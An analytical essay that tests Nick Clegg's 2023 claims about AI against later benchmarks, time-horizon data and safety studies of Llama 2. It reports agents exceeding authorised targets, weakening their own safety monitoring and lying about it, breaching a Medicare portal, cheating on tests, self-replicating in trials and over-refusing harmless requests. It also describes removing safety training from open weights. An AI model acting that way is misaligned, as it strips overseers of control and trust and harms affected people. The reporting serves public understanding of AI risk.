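# Nick Clegg's July 2023 claim that AI models are "quite stupid", checked against later progress

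## What Clegg said in July 2023, and what his critics said

Nick Clegg was deputy prime minister of the United Kingdom from 2010 to 2015. He joined Facebook, now Meta, in 2018, and in July 2023 he was its president of global affairs, a post he left after the 2024 American election, according to Semafor. In a Financial Times article and a BBC radio interview that July, he argued that warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) endangering humanity had run ahead of the technology, and that Meta could safely release its newest model, Llama 2, to the public. Headlines about the interview quoted his description of AI models as "quite stupid".

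Llama 2 is a large language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, first to predict the next word and then usually to answer, reason or act. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. Meta (2023) released Llama 2's weights on 18 July, free for research and commercial use. People could download a pretrained model, which had only learned to continue text, or conversational versions that had been fine-tuned, or trained further on a smaller set of examples. The fine-tuning included safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Meta's staff and outside testers had also red-teamed the model, which means they tested it by trying to make it behave badly.

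Clegg and Meta called this "open source", though the term strictly requires more. In *Risks of opening up AI*, Saran (2023) reported that Amanda Brock, head of the industry body OpenUK, considered the acceptable use policy in Meta's licence a significant limit. A more exact term is "open-weight model", meaning a model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI and Google kept their own leading models closed. In February 2023, Meta had offered the first Llama only to researchers, but someone leaked it online within a week.

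### The warnings Clegg was answering

Two public appeals that spring had put existential risk in the news, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The first was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published on 22 March by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks. Its signatories, who numbered 27,565 by early May, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. They wanted to use the time to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. They also wanted new regulators, liability for harm and oversight of large computing clusters. They did not ask anyone to withdraw a product already on the market.

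The signatories had both existing and future systems in mind. "Contemporary AI systems are now becoming human-competitive at general tasks", they wrote, and they raised propaganda and lost jobs in the same paragraph as "nonhuman minds" that might one day replace people. The proposed pause applied only to models that nobody had yet trained. In *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute answered the charge that the letter fed hype. It conceded that it might be wrong about how soon AI would match the best humans at almost any task, and also pointed to results already on record. Researchers had shown in 2022 that a drug-design model could generate new biochemical weapons, and OpenAI had documented how GPT-4, with prompting, could trick a hired worker into solving a Captcha, the puzzle that websites use to keep machines out.

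On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented a much shorter text, a single sentence saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories requested no particular measure and did not specify which systems they feared, but the press release attributed the risk to "advanced, future AI systems". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, signed, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said it was "not too early to put guardrails in place".

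### The Financial Times article

Clegg's article came out about a week before the Llama 2 launch. The Washington Post's newsletter The Technology 202 (2023) reported that the Financial Times had published it "this morning", and the same newsletter issue carried an interview Clegg had given on Tuesday. Axios' *Meta's double-headed Llama* (2023), dated 19 July, noted that Clegg "wrote last week" that safety sometimes requires closed models. The article therefore appeared in the week of 10 July, probably on the 11th or 12th. Clegg was already anticipating the launch, since he spoke of "LLaMA version two" in the newsletter interview.

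In extracts printed by Social Media Today, Clegg distinguished the "chatbot-style applications" of current language models from "supersized frontier models" that might in theory reach superintelligence, an ability far beyond any human's. He wrote that the most dystopian warnings were about a technological leap, or several. For now, people were "still in the foothills" and arguing over dangers they might meet "at the mountaintop". If such advances came to look more likely, a "different response" might be needed, but he thought there was time for "both the technology and the guardrails to develop". The term "frontier model" usually means one of the most capable models at a given date, and GPT-4 already was one. Clegg used it only for future systems, so it is unclear where the strongest models of 2023 fit in his distinction.

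Clegg spent the rest of the article arguing for openness. He said it was a mistake to assume that "releasing source code or model weights makes systems more vulnerable", and that outside developers find problems much faster than a company's own teams would. His example was BlenderBot 2, an earlier Meta chatbot. Researchers found they could trick it into remembering misinformation, and BlenderBot 3 was more resistant as a result. In further extracts quoted in National Technology News' *Openness around AI is ‘the way forward’*, he said that a few large corporations could not go on holding a foundational technology and called openness "the best antidote" to fears about AI.

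The BlenderBot example supports a narrower claim than the one Clegg drew from it. BlenderBot's flaw made it worse for honest users, so they had good reason to switch to the repaired version. Someone who wants to use a model for harm has no such reason, and can keep the old weights or retrain them.

In his newsletter interview, Clegg suggested what a "different response" might be. He said nobody thought the Llama models were "even remotely knocking on the door" of the high-capability systems that might need special licensing. He repeated the point to Axios after the launch, calling the models "much, much dumber" than artificial general intelligence, the hypothetical AI that could do most of what people can. He said tests on requests about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons had turned up only "very marginal" issues.

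### The Radio 4 interview

On Wednesday 19 July, the day after the launch, Clegg was interviewed on BBC Radio 4's morning news programme, *Today*. LBC's *Talk of AI dangers has ‘run ahead of the technology’* (2023) carried the Press Association's account. "My view is that the hype has somewhat run ahead of the technology", Clegg said. He said many existential warnings related to "models that don't currently exist", in which AI "develops an autonomy and agency on its own", thinks independently and reproduces. "The models that we're open-sourcing", he said, were "far, far, far short of that", and "in many ways they're quite stupid".

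Researchers later found ways to measure how far short the models fell. An agent is a model set up to pursue a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. Its time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

Clegg also explained why he considered the models "quite stupid". Taylor (2023), in *Meta top exec Nick Clegg says A.I. large language models are actually…*, quoted him as saying that the models were "vast textual databases" that worked like "great gigantic auto-fill tools", and that "they literally try and guess the next word in response to a prompt". He concluded that they had "no innate autonomous intelligence at all". "Databases" is a loose term, since a model's weights are numbers and not a store of documents. His description of guessing the next word fits pretraining well but leaves out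 the fine-tuning that Meta had given the conversational versions.

Clegg applied "quite stupid" to the models that Meta was releasing, but reporters and headline writers soon applied it more widely. The BBC's report, which MyJoyOnline reposted, opened with the statement that "current" AI models were quite stupid. Taylor's headline applied the phrase to large language models in general, and Neowin's *Generative AI labelled ‘quite stupid' by Meta's Nick Clegg* applied it to all generative AI. Firstpost's *‘Current AI Models are very stupid’* also changed "quite" to "very", inside quotation marks. Clegg had partly encouraged this, since his remark about hype concerned the technology as a whole, and the BBC reporter understood his next-word explanation to cover the models behind chatbots like ChatGPT. But the insult itself was about Llama, so GPT-4's abilities are not evidence against it.

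Accounts of his safety claim differ more significantly. The BBC report quotes Clegg as asserting "without any fear of contradiction" that Meta's models were "safer than any of the other AI LLMs which have been open-sourced" (LLM is short for large language model). Taylor reports the same comparison in nearly the same words. The Press Association's reporter paraphrased him as saying that Llama 2 was safer than any other language model "currently available on the internet", which would include closed products such as ChatGPT. That paraphrase also ran in The Independent and, with small changes of wording elsewhere in the article, in The Irish Times, both under the headline *Talk of AI dangers has ‘run ahead of the technology’*. All three outlets were printing one agency's text, so their agreement doesn't corroborate the paraphrase. The direct quotation is better evidence, and in it Clegg compares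 Meta's models only with other openly released models.

### The critics' case

Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton who had co-chaired the British government's AI review, objected that nobody had settled how to regulate such releases. She asked whether the industry could be trusted to regulate itself or would work with governments. She said open release was "a bit like giving people a template to build a nuclear bomb".

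Hall's nuclear comparison drew most of the attention, although she was not arguing about extinction. In a later interview, the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Professor Dame Wendy Hall FREng FRS*, she said that the media and the government were too preoccupied with existential threat, and she named misinformation as the immediate danger. Her questions about Llama 2 were who regulates the open versions, whether people can change them, and what people will do with them. Clegg's point that superintelligence did not exist does not answer any of them. Oli Buckley, a cyber security researcher at the University of East Anglia, thought the nuclear comparison understated one difficulty. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to reports of new Meta large language model, Llama 2*, he said that authorities can at least identify people who are buying the parts for a nuclear weapon, while it is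 much harder to tell who is exploiting AI. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute wanted public discussion of safeguards before release. She and several others also complained that Meta had not disclosed its training data, which weakened the argument that releasing the model allowed outside scrutiny.

In March 2023, the day after OpenAI announced GPT-4, its co-founder and chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told Vincent, in *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, that OpenAI had been "wrong" to share its research openly. He said that models were growing more powerful, that at some point it would be "quite easy" to do great harm with them, and that within a few years it would be "completely obvious to everyone" that open release was unwise. Reporters covering the July launch, among them Confino (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta’s A.I. models open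 source*, contrasted these remarks with Meta's decision.

He explained the argument more fully in April, in a talk recorded in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023). He thought open release was "a great thing" at low capability, because it keeps power from concentrating among those who build the models, but irresponsible past some threshold. His example was a model that could set up a biological research laboratory on a user's instruction, doing the paperwork, renting the space, hiring the technicians and gathering the results by itself. He did not think anyone was near this. He said that current capability was "still not that high" and that OpenAI was keeping its models closed mainly because of competition. OpenAI therefore had a commercial interest in the case for closed models, as Meta did in the case for open release.

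Sutskever and Clegg largely agreed on the state of the models in 2023, but differed over how soon it would change and what a developer should do in the meantime. Nobody can recall weights once the public has them, so a "different response" could hold back later models but would come too late for any open model that had already passed Sutskever's threshold. Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had worried in the same Verge article that capabilities were advancing faster than society could adapt, and she did not want individual companies deciding what to release.

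### Clegg's replies and his supporters

Clegg called Hall's comparison "complete hyperbole". He said Llama 2 could not generate images, let alone "build a bio weapon". He also denied that Meta was at a "T-junction" between open and closed AI, saying that other developers were releasing models all the time. He saw the question as how to release them responsibly, and cited months of stress-testing by 350 people. He "strongly agreed" that AI needed regulation, though a week earlier he had told The Technology 202 that the industry did not need a special licensing regime. He did not defend releasing every model. Anthony Cohn of the University of Leeds, another of the experts the Science Media Centre consulted, noted that Clegg had mentioned on air Meta's decision to hold back VoiceBox, its voice model.

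TheArticle's *For AI, Meta's release of Llama 2 is a game changer* also answered Hall, pointing out that any search engine already returns results for "bomb template". This argument is about marginal risk, the harm a released model makes possible beyond what people could already do with other tools, and it holds as long as models add little to what a search engine provides.

Others shared Clegg's doubts about the larger fears. On the day of the Llama 2 launch, more than 1,300 experts signed a British Computer Society letter describing AI as a force for good. Yann LeCun, who shares the nickname "godfather of AI" with Hinton and Bengio, had called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous", but he was not independent, since he was Meta's chief AI scientist. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, welcomed the release for a different reason. He said that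 if only large technology companies could control AI, a few organisations without democratic accountability would be policing the information society.

### The claims to check

Clegg's statements that month can be summarized as seven claims. The descriptions were true or false when he made them, the forecast's accuracy depends on later events, and the conditional requires something only if its condition is met.

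1. The models Meta was releasing were far short of autonomy and in many ways stupid. (Description, of Meta's models only.)
2. They only guess the next word and have no autonomous intelligence. (Description.)
3. Existential warnings concern models that do not exist, and the hype has outrun the technology. (Description, of the warnings and of AI as a whole in July 2023.)
4. Llama 2 is safer than other openly released models. (Description.)
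5. Releasing weights does not make systems more vulnerable. (Description, but a general one, so later releases bear on it too.)
6. There is time for the guardrails to develop along with the technology. (Forecast, with no date attached.)
7. If much more powerful AI becomes plausible, a different response may be needed. (Conditional.)

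## How far short of autonomy the models were, and how long that lasted

### Llama 2 and GPT-4 in July 2023

Meta published test results with Llama 2, so readers can check how "stupid" the model was by the standards of the day. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) compared the largest version, Llama 2 70B (for 70 billion weights), with OpenAI's models on several tests. GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic word problems that take two to eight steps, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve all of them. In one, a girl sells a given number of clips in April and half as many in May, and the model has to find the total. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law and medicine, with four options each, so guessing earns about 25%. HumanEval consists of short programming tasks, and the examiners run the resulting programs to see whether they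 work.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last column shows Meta's published scores for the conversational version of Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024. Test conditions differed somewhat between models, so small gaps mean little.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 70B | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 57.1 | 56.8 | 92.0 | 96.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 70.0 | 68.9 | 86.4 | 87.3 |
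| HumanEval (programming) | 48.1 | 29.9 | 67.0 | 89.0 |

Llama 2 got more than two in five of the arithmetic problems wrong and failed seven in ten of the programming problems. "Quite stupid" was harsh for a model that could answer two thirds of the knowledge questions, but it was fair about its reasoning. It was unfair to GPT-4, and the headline writers who applied it to all current models were wrong about the best of them.

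GPT-4 was still far from autonomous. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) reports that outside evaluators tested the model before its release in March 2023 and found it ineffective at copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding being shut down without human help. So Clegg could have said that models across the whole field were far from autonomous, but not that they were all stupid.

His description of Meta's own models was soon out of date. Llama 3.1 405B, released a year and five days after Llama 2, roughly matched GPT-4's 2023 score in general knowledge and was well ahead of it in programming. Some of the gain may come from old test questions being in the training data, but nobody could reasonably call a model with these scores stupid by the standards of July 2023.

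### Time horizons from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

Tests like these stop being informative once models score close to 100%. The time horizon, the human length of the tasks a model completes half the time, can keep rising as long as somebody supplies harder tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure and explains it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt more than a hundred tasks, and usually takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the human length of a task, the agent's probability of success is

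p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *b* sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h* the probability is exactly one half. The horizon measures difficulty and not working time, since agents usually finish several times faster than people on tasks they can do.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) put GPT-4's time horizon at about five minutes and that of OpenAI's o1, the leading model at the end of 2024, at about 40 minutes. OpenAI's o3 reached around 110 minutes in spring 2025, and GPT-5 reached 2 hours and 17 minutes that summer. The longest horizon METR had measured by the end of 2025 was 4 hours and 50 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a figure discussed in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026).

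The tests then began to run short of tasks long enough to measure the newest models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. In November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gave results on a new set that includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, put the result for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, with horizons doubling every 3.6 months.

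| Model | Released | Time horizon | Doublings since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 5 minutes | 0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about 40 hours | 8.9 |

The last column gives the number of doublings from GPT-4's horizon to each model's, calculated as the base-2 logarithm of their ratio. Astra's horizon is about 480 times as long as GPT-4's, or nearly nine doublings. An essay from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. A doubling time of 3.6 months is also about tenfold a year, so growth had not slowed by November.

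The individual figures are rough. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But such an error would shift old and new models alike, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. For the latest models, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for noise in the task lengths might cut the longest horizons by about 30%, and could not rule out 60%. Most human times in the November set are estimates, so the step from five hours to forty is the least certain in the table.

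Some doublings of the time horizon are easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 26 models and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Most of the increase from GPT-4 to o1 fell within that range, so counting doublings overstates progress in 2023 and 2024 relative to later progress.

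A bigger limitation is that METR's original tasks are self-contained, mostly concern software, and have answers that a computer can check. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, likewise found the recent acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics. METR's human times are also closer to those of a new hire or a freelancer than to those of someone who knows the project, so a week-long horizon does not mean that a model can replace an employee for a week.

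### "Auto-fill tools"

Clegg thought the models lacked intelligence because they only guessed the next word. In the BBC report that MyJoyOnline reposted, he described them as "basically joining dots in enormous datasets of text". This was a reasonable simplification for Llama 2. Its pretraining rewarded only next-word prediction, and Meta's fine-tuning mainly taught it which answers people preferred.

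OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Both were also trained extensively with a different method, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the procedure. The model writes several long attempts at the same mathematics problem, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one. For programming tasks, the program runs the code. Training then makes the words of attempts that score above the group's average more likely, and the words of those that score below it less likely. Because nobody has to show the model how to reach the answer, it can find methods that are not in any text it has copied.

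DeepSeek trained one version, R1-Zero, without first giving it human examples of reasoning. During this training, its score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its attempts also grew longer, and it began to go back and check its steps. OpenAI reported in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) that o1 scored 74% on the same competition, compared with 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o.

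Even without this training, a model "guessing the next word" may plan ahead. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traced the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that does not write out long reasoning. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, candidate rhymes such as "rabbit" were already active inside it before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". This is good evidence that the model picked the rhyme first and chose the earlier words to reach it. However, the evidence covers one model and short texts, and the researchers' method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

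Clegg was right about how models produce their output. They still mostly write text one small piece at a time, each depending on what came before. They rely heavily on writing out their working to reason, and their performance drops sharply when researchers forbid it. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* put Astra's horizon without written reasoning at probably 15 to 40 minutes, on a different set of tasks from METR's. That is still far more than the same researchers had expected. Their median forecast, from data up to April 2026, was that such horizons could exceed seven minutes by 2028. Clegg's argument was weak where he inferred "no innate autonomous intelligence at all" from word-guessing, because writing an answer piece by piece puts no obvious limit on the computation behind it.

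### Autonomy and reproduction

Clegg, as quoted in The Irish Times, was referring to warnings about AI that acts on its own and can also "reproduce itself". These are separate abilities, and the evidence for each is different.

By 2026 companies were giving agents long tasks with little supervision, and some agents did things nobody had asked for. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on its standard setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR could not give the model a firm time horizon because the figure depended so heavily on how METR counted the cheating.

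Similar behaviour also occurred outside the laboratory. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, 2026) reported that by 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June. In June one of its agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), though the prime minister considered the direct effects minor. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) described two further cases from later in October, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so.

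These agents were pursuing tasks that people had given them. OpenAI said that the monitoring cases could be "benign" over-persistence, though it had no satisfying explanation, and the cases don't establish that the agents had formed ambitions of their own. If that is what Clegg meant by autonomy, the models he described may still not exist. But an agent can break into a data portal without ambitions of its own, so the distinction is less reassuring than it was in 2023. The behaviour also varies between models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and Astra never did.

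In December 2024, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that Meta's own Llama 3.1 70B had made a working copy of itself in half of their trials. Qwen2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, did so in nine out of ten. The paper's title, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, overstates the result. The researchers had told the models to replicate, and the models did not have to overcome the obstacles they would meet outside a laboratory, such as paying for computers or staying undetected.

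The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, covered more of those obstacles in *RepliBench* (2025). Given ten attempts at each task, the best of its five models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded at least half the time in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, but in only nine groups on the hardest versions. The institute concluded that current models posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving quickly. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, it reported success rates on its simplified replication tests of about 5% for models from 2023 and about 60% for the best of 2025, but still thought a real attempt unlikely to succeed. Clegg's "far, far, far short" was accurate for Llama 2, but by the end of 2025 it would have overstated how far models still fell short.

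### Forecasts and outcomes

Clegg did not name the forecasts he considered hype. The Future of Life Institute's letter described the systems of March 2023 as "becoming human-competitive at general tasks", which looks premature given that GPT-4's time horizon on software tasks was about five minutes. Predictions with dates are a better test because anyone can check them.

In 2022 experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction, took part in a Forecasting Research Institute tournament on long-term risks. The institute published the results in July 2023, the month of Clegg's interview. The median superforecaster expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. In a follow-up, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025),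 the institute reported that superforecasters had put the chance of a gold by 2025 at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

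Forecasters who were paying close attention also underestimated progress. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By March she thought her forecasts were much too conservative. Astra's time horizon of a working week is at about the top of her January range.

In mathematics and software, AI advanced faster than well-informed people predicted, which is the opposite of what Clegg's remark would lead one to expect. These are the fields where AI has advanced fastest, so the misses don't show that every forecast was too cautious. They also don't settle the argument about extinction. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38% and the median expert put it at 3%, and it is too early to confirm or refute either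 estimate.

### What models still do badly

Sceptics in late 2026 had better evidence than Clegg did, and much of it concerned reliability. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, their average fell to 86%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The researchers built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so models would fail less often in ordinary use. But an agent that takes hundreds of steps has many chances to fail.

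Models are also weak at research. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026). After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, although the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" it within a year (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

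Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, made the broadest attack, using figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, models could handle tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart gave lengths 33 and 41 times greater, respectively. Naam compared the company data with these extrapolations rather than METR's direct measurements, and some of the tasks that staff assigned may have been impossible. But the gap is too wide for these caveats to explain all of it, and OpenAI reported that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones.

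This evidence supports scepticism about AI hype in 2026, because a model with a week-long time horizon can't be relied on to do a week of professional work. It gives much less support to what Clegg said in 2023. He dismissed the existential warnings because the models lacked autonomy and intelligence, whereas today's sceptics are mostly documenting unreliability and poor judgement in systems that can already act for long stretches without supervision. An unreliable agent is a poor replacement for a researcher, but it can still do harm, as the Medicare case showed.

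## Whether releasing the weights was safe

In July 2023, Clegg claimed that Llama 2 was safer than other openly released models and that releasing a model's weights does not make it more vulnerable. Researchers could check the first claim by prompting the model as Meta released it. Whether the second is true depends on how capable the model is and what people can do with a downloaded copy.

### Llama 2 as Meta shipped it

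The 350 testers Clegg mentioned were employees, contractors and outside vendors, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law. Touvron and colleagues report that the testers tried to get help with crimes such as human trafficking, as well as unqualified medical advice and private information. Some early versions would call a request inappropriate and then fulfil it anyway. Meta retrained the model on the testers' conversations, tested it again, and counted how many prompts leading to a prohibited answer a tester could find per hour. For the smallest model, Llama 2 7B, the figure fell from 1.8 to 0.45, a large improvement, though a patient user could still get harmful answers. The testers looked only for harmful output in English.

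Meta also compared its conversational models with others on about 2,000 hostile prompts, and Meta's models broke the rules about as often as ChatGPT or less often. But Meta had chosen the prompts and written the rules, so independent tests are better evidence. *SimpleSafetyTests* (Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues, 2023) gave 15 models 100 requests that almost any model should refuse, such as one for an effective scam email, and trained annotators judged the answers. *HarmBench* (2024) used a larger, more varied set that also included requests for copyrighted text. The table shows how often models gave an unsafe answer or went along with a harmful request when asked directly.

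| Model | Weights | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | open | 0% | 3.1% |
| Vicuna 13B | open | 24% | 20.0% |
| Mistral 7B | open | 49% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4 | closed | 1% | 20.9% |
| Claude 2.1 | closed | 0% | 1.9% |

Mistral 7B came out two months after Clegg spoke, but Vicuna was already available, as was Dolly v2, which gave unsafe answers to 69% of the requests in SimpleSafetyTests. The closest open competitor, Falcon 40B, gave one unsafe answer in 100, too small a difference from Llama 2's zero to mean anything. SimpleSafetyTests also cautions that a score of zero only means the test found no problem. HarmBench tried a range of attacks designed to get around safety training. They succeeded less often on average against the two smaller Llama 2 models than against any other open model, but no model resisted every attack.

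Broader comparisons gave similar results. *TrustLLM* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2024) ranked 16 models using more than 30 datasets. Closed models were generally more trustworthy than open ones, but Llama 2 beat closed models on many tasks. In *From GPT-4 to Gemini and Beyond* (2024), Llama 2 70B had better safety results than GPT-4, Google's Gemini Pro and the open model Mixtral. Clegg's claim was therefore about right for the conversational versions, and he could have made a similar claim about some closed models.

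The claim fails for the pretrained versions, which Meta released on the same day without safety training. On ToxiGen, a test of how often a model produces hateful text about social groups, the pretrained Llama 2 13B did so 26.1% of the time, the worst result of any pretrained model in Meta's comparison. The pretrained 70B model scored 24.6%, compared with 0.01% for its conversational version. Meta had left toxic material in the training data, partly so that developers could use the models to detect hate speech, and it told developers to add safety training before deploying a pretrained model.

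Along with their low scores, the conversational versions refused too many harmless requests. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as "Where can I buy a can of coke?" Llama 2 70B fully refused 38% of them and partly refused another 21.6%, while GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% and partly refused 2%. Sun and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B refused 57% of the harmless prompts in another test. These prompts are meant to be confusing, and Meta put the rate of mistaken refusals on ordinary requests at about 0.05%. But a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on SimpleSafetyTests, so part of Llama 2's lead reflects caution rather than good judgement.

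Meta responded to the criticism by dropping the system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before each conversation, and full refusals on XSTest fell to 14%. In a different test, described in *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025), Meta's later Llama 3.3 refused only 5.4% of harmless prompts. Clegg had promised this sort of outside correction, but it did not require open weights, since Röttger and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-4 through OpenAI's ordinary paid service.

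### Altered copies

Within months of the release, researchers showed that safety training could be cheaply removed from downloaded copies of Llama 2. Users who wanted a model without safeguards could also start from a pretrained version, which had none. The good test results therefore show how the model behaves for an honest user and are little guide to what a determined attacker could do with it.

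Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, explain why a developer cannot undo a release. It can ask websites to stop offering the weights, but it cannot delete the copies people already have, and those people can share them directly. When someone runs a copy on their own computer, the developer cannot see or block the requests. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but a malicious user can ignore it. Some developers of closed models let customers fine-tune them, and customers have removed safeguards that way, but the developer can then close the account or withdraw the service.

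Clegg's BlenderBot example does not apply to safety training, because someone who wants to misuse a model has no reason to switch to the repaired version. Finding a weakness in Llama 2's refusals could help Meta build a better Llama 3, but it did not fix the copies of Llama 2 that people had already downloaded. Openness does help people find flaws, as Clegg said, but he was wrong to infer that it leaves a system no more vulnerable.

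Open weights are useful for more than finding flaws. Kapoor and colleagues point out that some research on how models work internally is impossible without the weights, and that scientists cannot repeat an experiment if a company has retired the model. Some researchers also need a model without safety filters, for instance to simulate how people behave online, including when they are abusive. The HarmBench researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 13B to judge whether other models' answers were harmful, and it did this more accurately than any existing classifier they tried. They also developed a new kind of safety training and tested it on a version of Mistral 7B, which then complied with 15% of direct harmful requests, compared with 67.8% for a similar model without the new training.

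Researchers cannot study everything about a model from its weights alone. For example, tracing how it acquired a bias usually also requires the undisclosed training data. But the release let outside researchers build tools and methods that they could not have built through a chat window, and any judgement of the release has to weigh those gains against the harm it caused.

### What harm followed

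The relevant harm is the marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add. Kapoor and colleagues assess it in six steps, comparing open models with both closed models and older tools. An analyst identifies the threat, describes the existing risk, and lists the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, asks how easily new defences could reduce the added risk, and states the assumptions behind the answer.

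They worked through the example of attackers who use AI to find flaws in software:

1. The attackers might be individuals, small groups or governments.
2. They already had free tools for finding flaws automatically, and they need only one flaw, while defenders have to protect against all of them.
3. Defenders could use the same tools, build several layers of protection, and pay people who report flaws.
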